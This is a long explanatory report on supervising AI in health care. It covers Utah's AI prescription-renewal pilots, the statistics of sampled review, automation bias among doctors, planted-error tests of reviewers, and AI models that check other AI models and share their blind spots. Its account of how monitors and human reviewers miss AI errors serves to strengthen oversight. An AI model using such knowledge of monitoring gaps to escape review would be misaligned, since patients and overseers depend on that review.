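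After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a doctor, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they come from a service in which a doctor approved every renewal.

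### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without such a decision, they said, may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported them in May.

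The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the service already met the standard of care. They also said that other doctors had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that such letters should come from public meetings. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a working group.

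The reply answers the claim that patients were in danger in April well, but it says little about the later phases, which were the main reason for worry. Doctronic's own *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which was not how phase one worked.

The dispute depends partly on how doctors ordinarily renew prescriptions. Doctronic argues in its proposal to the state that they often renew without any clinical contact. If so, the AI may ask more questions than the person it replaces, and some users told the state that it took a more thorough history. The board describes what a renewal should involve, which may be much more than what usually happens. Neither side has published how often a doctor's review of a routine renewal changes anything.

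*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford Law School's summary of an article by Mello, notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and then check for other problems. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of these visits. For someone who would otherwise have run out of blood pressure tablets, though, getting the renewal may matter more than missing the visit.

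### Pilots for psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah has approved several similar services. Legion Health's covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the service to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results, whether 91% or 97%, would fail the first test, though the two companies may define agreement differently.

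Legion's software must also hand a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts. Doctronic's list includes antidepressants too, including nortriptyline, which is dangerous in overdose. The eight-part assessment in Doctronic's contract covers side effects and symptoms but doesn't mention suicide. If Rosa took nortriptyline, she could request another 90 days' supply while considering an overdose. The software's general safety checks might stop her, and in phase one a doctor might ask about suicidal thoughts. In phase three, probably no doctor would see her request.

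Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its software diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. It may prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments, and only to adults without severe acne.

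Accounts differ on how many doctors approve each of Nolla's prescriptions at first. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one, while the state's published answers on such pilots require two.

| Pilot | Before action | After action | Sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the contract |
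| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla, according to ASCO AI in Oncology | 100 patients, one doctor | 500 patients, daily review | Weekly sample | Not reported |
| Nolla, according to the state | All prescriptions, two doctors | Weekly review | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed exclusions |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires that, after a serious adverse event or critical failure in a pilot like Nolla's, the company tell the state within 24 hours and return to full human review. Such a rule should be standard, but most plans for withdrawing supervision describe only how to reduce it. The rule works only if someone notices the event. Officials also have about 40 new proposals to assess, according to their slides for the board.

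### What 250 clean cases can establish

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 250 renewals would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A lower rate would produce the same clean record more often.

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors. If the next 1,000 cases also contain no serious errors, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.24%, or 240 errors. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, doctors would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

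The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, perhaps because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation, the highest plausible rate of serious errors after 250 apparently clean cases is 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the software stays the same, so a company that tunes its system after phase one should, strictly speaking, start counting again.

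The AI's true rate of serious errors could be close to zero rather than 1.2%, and doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions. But a review of 250 cases can only show whether the software is often badly wrong. It can catch a system that mixes up two common drugs, but it will probably miss one that harms one patient in a thousand.

#### How many errors a sample lets through

Sampling protects patients less than the percentages suggest. When doctors check a random 10% of renewals, each error has a 90% chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one is:

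**chance of seeing an error = 1 − (1 − share sampled)^(number of errors)**

If doctors review a 10% sample, the same kind of error has to happen 29 times before there is a 95% chance that they have seen it at least once. The contract also allows a sample of only 5%, which raises the number to 59. It is also 59 if a doctor reviews 10% but catches only half of the errors she reads.

A service that processes 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every thousand would take more than 14 months to make 29 such errors. A busier service would reach that number sooner, but just as many patients would have received a wrong prescription. For each error found in a 10% sample, there are on average nine others that nobody has reviewed.

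Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. If the AI began to mishandle 5% of renewals for one drug, a sample of a few hundred renewals of that drug would almost certainly reveal it. Doctronic could also make better use of the same doctors' hours by having them read every blood thinner renewal and very few for vitamin D. Pharmacists, who know which renewals come from the AI and can send any of them to a doctor, may catch some errors that sampling misses. Patients' complaints may also reveal some, but a patient who slowly gets worse on an outdated dose may not connect the decline with the renewal.

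Phase two still gives patients some protection, because a doctor who reads a 90-day renewal soon after the AI issues it can phone the patient before they have taken most of the tablets. Reviewing renewals after they are issued works well for harm that builds up over weeks, such as that from untreated high blood pressure, but is much less useful when the first few doses of a new drug combination could cause a serious bleed.

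### A stronger test in breast screening

Researchers in Sweden tested removing a human check far more rigorously. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In a randomized trial of about 106,000 women, one group's mammograms were still read this way, without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Interim results showed that using the software this way reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

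The researchers then waited to see who developed cancer before the next screening. These interval cancers include tumours that the readers missed, so counting them shows the outcomes of wrong decisions without relying on a reviewer's opinion. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the group screened without AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the test for non-inferiority, which allowed a rate at most 20% higher. Screening with AI also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

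The trial needed so many women because interval cancers are rare. Among 250 women who had the usual double reading, the expected number is below 0.5. A trial the size of Doctronic's first phase would most likely have found none, and would have looked like a success even if the AI had been considerably worse than a second radiologist.

The Swedish result is much better evidence than agreement between an AI and its reviewers, but it supports removing only one of two human checks, since a radiologist still read every mammogram. It can't show that Utah's third phase would be safe, because at least nine in ten renewals would get no doctor's review.

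Utah could copy the method by randomly assigning patients to renewals with or without a doctor's prior review, then counting hospital admissions and serious drug reactions over the following months. If 1% of reviewed patients had such an event, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% among the unreviewed patients. That is much smaller than the Swedish trial, and a renewal service for a whole state would soon have enough patients.

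### A scale of clinical autonomy

"Human oversight" can describe both a doctor who approves each prescription and a doctor who reviews one in twenty a month later. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale that distinguishes these two arrangements. The last column of the table applies the scale to some of the services above and to two simple examples.

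| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provide information | A searchable set of guidelines |
| A1, advisory decision support | Advise a clinician, who decides and acts | AI Consult at Penda's clinics |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must authorize | Doctronic in phase one |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval of each case | Doctronic in phases two and three |
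| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt what it does | Software that adjusts a patient's drugs for months |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A1, software gives advice. At A2, it prepares an action, such as a prescription, that a person can carry out with a click. Liu and Liu require that person to give explicit and informed approval for that particular case, so a doctor who signs a batch unread wouldn't meet this requirement. At A3, the software begins to act without that approval.

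On this scale, the largest change in Utah comes after the first 250 prescriptions in a drug group, when the software moves from A2 to A3. The later move from full retrospective review to sampling doesn't change the level, but it greatly reduces the chance that anyone will notice a mistake. The level alone is therefore a poor guide to safety, and regulators also need to know how many decisions someone reviews afterwards and how soon.

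The scale applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. In the Swedish trial, the software only advised the radiologist about what was on the mammogram, which is A1. But it also selected which images a second radiologist would read, apparently without anyone approving each choice, which looks more like A3. Classifying the whole system as "decision support" would overlook this selection task, which saved most of the work.

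Liu and Liu also propose a written scope of practice for software, similar to the limits on a lay worker, and a safety case that justifies the software's authority with evidence from the place where it will operate. If the conditions for safe use no longer hold, the service should withhold the action, drop to a lower level or stop. Liu and Liu don't treat higher levels as a goal, and a service may do best to stay at A1 or A2. The scale is still a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people classify the same system the same way and whether using the scale improves care.

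### Who answers for a decision nobody reviewed

A clinician who delegates a task generally has to choose someone competent, give proper instructions and supervise. If she does all that and the delegate still makes a mistake, she is usually not negligent, though the delegate's employer may have to pay damages. An injured patient can bring a claim against the worker, the supervisor and the organisation. Software can't be negligent or lose a licence, so a patient it injures has to claim against the people and companies that make or use it.

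In Utah, a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription renewal. According to the state's published answers, the doctor approves a renewal either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. The protocol resembles a standing order, which lets nurses give vaccines without asking a doctor each time. But a nurse who follows a standing order has her own licence and is expected to notice when it doesn't suit the patient. With Doctronic, the doctor may never have seen the request, and the pharmacist may be the first professional who does.

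In the contract, the licensing division agrees not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", but the division has agreed not to enforce several of them for this one act.

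Patients can still sue. A court would have to decide whether a doctor whose name is on thousands of decisions she hasn't read was careless or reasonably relied on a system the state allowed. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is also unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to court.

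Stanford Law School noted in March that Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for the system. The state now bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. Doctronic says it has such a policy. The insurance requirement makes it more likely that money will be available for compensation, but a liability insurer normally pays only when somebody is liable, and the requirement doesn't determine who that is.

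Federal law adds another uncertainty. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA apparently decided not to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, but that doesn't settle whether Nolla's software needs review, and the agency could change its mind.

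#### Illinois and the limits on AI therapy

Illinois chose a much stricter rule for talking therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans that no professional reviews and approves. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

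This roughly keeps AI therapy at A2 or below on the autonomy scale, however good the evidence becomes. The law would clearly cover a company that offered Therabot to people in Illinois as therapy. It would probably not cover the general-purpose chatbot Rosa used, because the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the word "therapy", but avoiding it doesn't make a chatbot safer for someone who uses it as therapy.

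The law may also affect human lay counsellors. It exempts peer support and religious counselling, but a lay counsellor who delivers a structured treatment for depression might count as an unlicensed therapist, even with a clinical supervisor. A legislature that wants to stop unsupervised AI could protect programmes like the one in Massachusetts by requiring supervision instead of a provider's licence.

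Utah regulates mental health chatbots more lightly. A 2025 law allows companies to offer them, but requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they may do with personal information. Users therefore know that they are talking to software, but the disclosure doesn't give them a person to contact.

#### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and AI in medical devices that need an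 outside body's approval.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for emergency triage and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to check each decision. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company could argue that reviewing a sample is enough for routine prescription renewals. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. A regulator who wanted doctors to review every AI prescription in advance would need to base that requirement on medical law or on the risks of the particular service.

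A general-purpose chatbot like Rosa's would probably fall outside Article 14 unless its developer intended it for medical use. In the EU, her family might still have a claim against the developer under new product liability rules, which explicitly treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The family wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they would normally have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her death.

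## Whether the remaining supervisor, human or AI, catches errors

Utah's plan and the EU's rules both rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong, but people often don't. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, can remove much of the protection from a service even when a doctor still signs every decision. Software could do the checking instead, which would ease the shortage of supervisors, but patients would be safer only if the checker didn't make the same mistakes as the software it checks.

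### Doctors who receive wrong advice

To measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, and the simplest way is to plant them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

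The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the first group didn't receive, and the trial can't show that they would have done better alone. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it.

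Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

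No hospital would knowingly buy software that is wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, so reviewers in practice would see fewer errors than reviewers in these experiments. But they wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them, because someone who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has more reason to trust the next one than someone who keeps seeing errors.

The harm from missed errors appears smaller when the AI's error rate is more realistic. In the randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, a pathologist got a diagnosis wrong by adopting the software's mistake. Those 12 are about one in 440 of all readings, but a tenth of those in which the software was wrong. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the software's mistakes in the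 other 90%, because they may have got some of those cases wrong independently.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients that found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the assessments from the notes of those who didn't, so wholesale copying is unlikely. This is much weaker evidence about what doctors did for the few patients for whom the chatbot was wrong, and the result would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot altogether.

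Software can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and used an unusually high share of difficult cases. Still, it is a warning for any service in which a supervisor looks mainly at what the software flags.

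The usual remedy is to show reviewers the software's reasons so that they might spot a bad one. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues tested this with written cases and found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Human supervisors who know a case only through the worker's account may therefore be similarly misled when that account is wrong.

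Review can make good output worse, too. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it had 74%, and GPT-4 alone had 92%. If a reviewer is less accurate than the software, some of her corrections will introduce errors. She is still useful if she knows something the software doesn't, for example from meeting the patient, but a second, less accurate reading of the same notes may achieve little.

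### Doctors' skill after working with AI

A reviewer also needs the skill to do the task herself, and may lose it if software does most of the task for her. The evidence for this comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use there. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomized, and once doctors had AI they may have used it more for some kinds of patients than others, so the fall does not prove that anyone lost skill.

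Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) soon responded to the study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that doctors naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and may use their attention better elsewhere. They considered this dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails or misleads. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

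A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of patients before AI and 30.0% after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results did not come from entirely separate research teams.

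Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial also doesn't rule out a fall among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. The rate for the six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%.

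A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found that detection without AI held up over three years. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often when they worked without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients were not randomized, so differences between them might also explain the result. If the letter is right, care could get worse even as the detection rate rises.

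Nobody has done a comparable study of therapists' supervisors or of doctors who approve prescriptions. The next generation of supervisors may matter more than the present one. Ana's supervisor, a clinical social worker, has treated depressed people herself, but if software takes over most such treatment, future supervisors will have had less practice at the work they judge.

### How many cases one reviewer can check

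There is no established safe number of cases per reviewer. Time pressure can matter, though perhaps by making errors larger rather than more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). The rate of these harmful switches stayed much the same under time pressure, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth. The numbers were too small for a formal test.

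The rarity of errors may be a bigger problem than the shortage of time. In laboratory experiments reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading prescriptions is a different task, but someone checking the output of good software is also looking for something rare.

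Suppose a doctor reviews AI decisions for six hours a day and spends three minutes on each, so she checks 120 a day. If one in 1,000 contains a serious error, she meets one about every eight working days. If the service gives her 30 seconds per decision, she can check 720 a day and will meet errors more often, but she has little time to recognise them. A manager who counts only completed reviews would see a sixfold gain in productivity. To set a sensible limit, the service has to measure how many errors she catches at each pace.

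### When a reviewer changes nothing

The psychologist who read every AI message in the Swedish feedback trial changed none of them. That could mean that the messages were good or that she had stopped reading closely, and the same goes for high approval rates among Utah's reviewers. A count of corrections can't separate the two, because it depends on both:

**corrections = errors in the output × share of errors the reviewer notices**

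Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override AI as a possible safety indicator. That rate is ambiguous on its own, because it could fall if the software improves or if clinicians get tired.

The service can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting some in her queue and counting how many she catches. Airport security has long done something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 genuine outputs, corrects six, and catches 15 of 20 planted errors. She notices about 75% of errors, so there were probably about eight genuine ones, and she missed about two. If she caught only five of the 20 but still corrected six genuine outputs, there were probably about 24 genuine errors, and about 18 reached patients.

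The method helps even when she corrects none of the genuine outputs. If she catches 19 of 20 planted errors and changes none of the 1,000 genuine outputs, the rule of three puts the highest plausible error rate at about 0.3%. If she catches only two of the 20, that limit rises to about 3%, and her clean record is very weak evidence that the outputs are accurate. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of her catch rate, since catching 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The service therefore has to keep testing her or pool results across reviewers.

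Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A tenfold overdose is easy to create and easy to spot, but a plausible renewal for someone who should have stopped the drug a year ago is harder to create and harder to spot. The tests cannot include kinds of error that nobody has thought of. The service must also ensure that a planted error never reaches a patient, for example by using invented patients whose records exist only in the review queue. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If knowing this makes them more attentive, that is a benefit, provided that the tests continue.

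Many services may not even have a reviewer to test. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The article is a short news item that doesn't identify the review, so the finding is little more than a lead to follow up. The headline also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have oversight that a research paper doesn't mention. Even if all 12 deployments lacked formal oversight, about a fifth of such deployments overall could still have it.

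### Software that rates lay workers and advises their supervisors

Software that rates therapy sessions typically transcribes a recording and identifies who is speaking. A model then scores each skill in the text on a rating scale, perhaps adding quotations and suggestions. The same tool could send these to the worker as feedback or list sessions that a supervisor should hear. Errors can occur at each stage. If the transcript leaves out a long silence or a change in someone's voice, the model can't take it into account. The supervisor in Cape Town noticed one provider's discomfort by listening to her.

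Evidence on the quality of AI ratings and feedback is mixed. *An AI Perspective on Counseling Supervision* (Brinck, Soldner and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which AI gave consistently higher marks than counselling professors. Participants also found the professors' feedback clearer, deeper, more practical and more relevant. In another study it cites, trainees in Gestalt therapy rated ChatGPT-4's feedback at least as highly as human supervisors' on several points, including its empathic approach. Trainees may like a supervisor who praises everything, so their opinions are weak evidence.

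Inflated scores matter most when they decide who may treat patients. On a scale like SUMMIT's, software that adds half a point to each of the 20 items adds 10 points out of 80. It could rank every counsellor in the right order and still pass some who should have failed. If the software added the same amount to every counsellor's score, the programme could raise the pass mark, but it would have to check that the weakest counsellors' scores are not inflated the most. Software should agree with human raters about as closely as SUMMIT's raters agreed with one another.

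Recordings from Shamiri, a programme in Kenya, would be hard for software to score. Its lay providers run group sessions in secondary schools and are often only a few years older than their pupils, so the software would have to separate many young voices, some of which may switch between English and Swahili. Good agreement with professors on sessions between one American counsellor and one client would not show that the software works here. A programme like Shamiri would need its own supervisors to score a set of recordings without seeing the software's marks, and to repeat this when the model changes.

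Such software could still help because supervisors hear so few sessions. The supervisor in Cape Town listened to about one recording in ten. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 sessions a patient hints at suicide and the counsellor fails to respond. A supervisor who hears a random tenth of the sessions and misses nothing in them would find one of these failures on average. Software that checks all 1,000 sessions and detects only 60% of the failures would find six. It will also raise false alarms, and the supervisor may stop worrying about sessions it doesn't flag, as the eye-tracking study suggests. She should therefore listen to the flagged sessions and a random few of the others.

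Feedback from software can change how lay helpers write. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, randomized 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online support platform. All of them replied to posts from people in distress, and half had an AI tool that suggested ways to make their replies more empathic. Replies written with the tool scored about 20% higher for empathy, and about 39% higher among volunteers who said they found such replies hard to write. But a model scored the replies, and they were not sent to the people who had written the posts, so it is unknown whether anyone would have felt better.

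#### The Zanzibar chatbot

In Zanzibar, software advises supervisors, who still do the supervising themselves. D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* describes a Swahili chatbot on WhatsApp that reviews each month's health data for trends. If diarrhoea is increasing, it offers the supervisor possible causes and advice for families. She can then get talking points, the relevant protocols and pictures, and an agenda for her monthly meeting with community health workers.

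Every supervisor in the pilot reported feeling fully prepared for meetings, and 95% felt more confident about answering questions accurately. That confidence doesn't show that their answers were accurate, and D-tree doesn't report the number of supervisors, a comparison group or any check on their answers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to be more confident when they had AI support, but they diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

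The chatbot probably saves time, and it keeps a person in the meeting who can answer questions and hear when the advice doesn't suit a particular village. But it works from monthly health data, not observation of the workers. If a worker fails to recognise sick children and those children are never recorded, the chatbot has no trend to report. D-tree wants every community health supervisor in Zanzibar to have it, so a mistake in its talking points could reach every group in the same month.

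Ethiopia's HEP Assist affects individual patients more directly. According to Last Mile Health, workers call about eight times over two months on average, and nearly half the calls involve complex clinical reasoning. The clinical supervisors who take these calls can correct the AI's advice before passing it on. Before the charity removes them from the conversation, it could roughly estimate the protection it would lose by recording how often they correct the AI and by planting errors in practice calls to see how many they stop.

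### AI that checks AI

The value of having one AI system check another depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. Suppose a provider misses 100 of every 1,000 dangerous cases. A checker whose errors are independent of the provider's might miss 20 of those 100, while one that tends to miss the same cases as the provider might miss 80.

Testing a checker alone may not reveal whether it shares the provider's blind spots. A checker that shares them and one that doesn't could both recognise 80% of all dangerous cases, but the first would do better on the cases the provider has already caught, where its help isn't needed. A buyer therefore has to test a checker on cases the provider missed.

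An AI checker will probably share some errors with the AI it supervises. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the most accurate models tended to make similar errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from a second supplier therefore probably reduces shared errors, but by less than one might hope.

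Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested AI checkers in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

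The result is encouraging because the doctors still made the decisions and the warning showed them where to look. But the researchers had planted the errors. Other models may easily spot planted errors and still make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. The trial supports the warning light as a way to get doctors' attention, but it can't show how often the light would come on for genuine mistakes.

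ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has a programme called ADVOCATE that aims to develop AI agents to help care for people with heart disease, and a separate supervisory agent to monitor them. Using separate software is a sensible start, but a supervisory agent that has access only to a care agent's conversations and summaries would, like Utah's reviewers, miss anything the care agent failed to ask about. It would be more independent if it also had pharmacy records, hospital admissions and weights from the patient's scales.

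Independent information may matter more than an independent model. Mali's supervisors got this information by questioning households without the worker present. A service could do the same for AI by having someone phone a random sample of patients. The caller could ask questions the software had left out, so she would not need to be cleverer than the software to catch its errors.

Software does have an advantage in finding patterns across many patients. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis before anyone had independently evaluated it. An evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't work out those figures, but a program that continuously compares alerts with later diagnoses could, as long as the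 diagnoses don't depend on the alerts.

### What still needs a person with authority to act

Software can plausibly do some of the work in every part of supervision, though the evidence is much stronger for some tasks than others.

| Part of supervision | What software can plausibly do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Apply the same age, severity and exclusion rules to every patient | Set the limits and decide on exceptions |
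| Competence check | Play a patient in practice sessions and suggest a score | Decide who may treat patients |
| Observation and feedback | Go through every session and suggest improvements | Listen to a sample, including sessions with no flag |
| Case review | List patients who have missed sessions or are not improving | Find out what nobody recorded and change the plan |
| Escalation | Raise an alarm at any hour | Speak to the patient and arrange care |
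| Support for the worker | Show who has had many distressing cases | Reduce her caseload and talk to her after a bad day |
| A named person | Keep a record of decisions | Take responsibility for them |

The tasks in the last column mostly require authority. Ana's supervisor could get Rosa to a psychiatrist that afternoon because the psychiatrist's service accepted her judgement. The supervisor could also have stopped Ana from seeing patients. A program may recognise the danger just as well, but it can get Rosa an appointment only if someone has agreed in advance to accept its referrals and kept time free for them.

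People who review AI often lack such authority too. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty when they use AI. The sample is tiny, but the problem fits what *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clear responsibility for monitoring and correcting a clinical system. To really supervise the software, a reviewer who keeps finding the same mistake needs to be able to restrict the software and reach someone who can repair it, as well as correct each error.

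A service can also give software some authority. It might let a monitoring program block any renewal that breaks a rule, or return the whole service to full human review when errors pass a fixed limit. An automatic stop doesn't depend on a manager who would rather keep the service running. But patients will still need their tablets the next morning, so the service must have doctors with enough time to take over.
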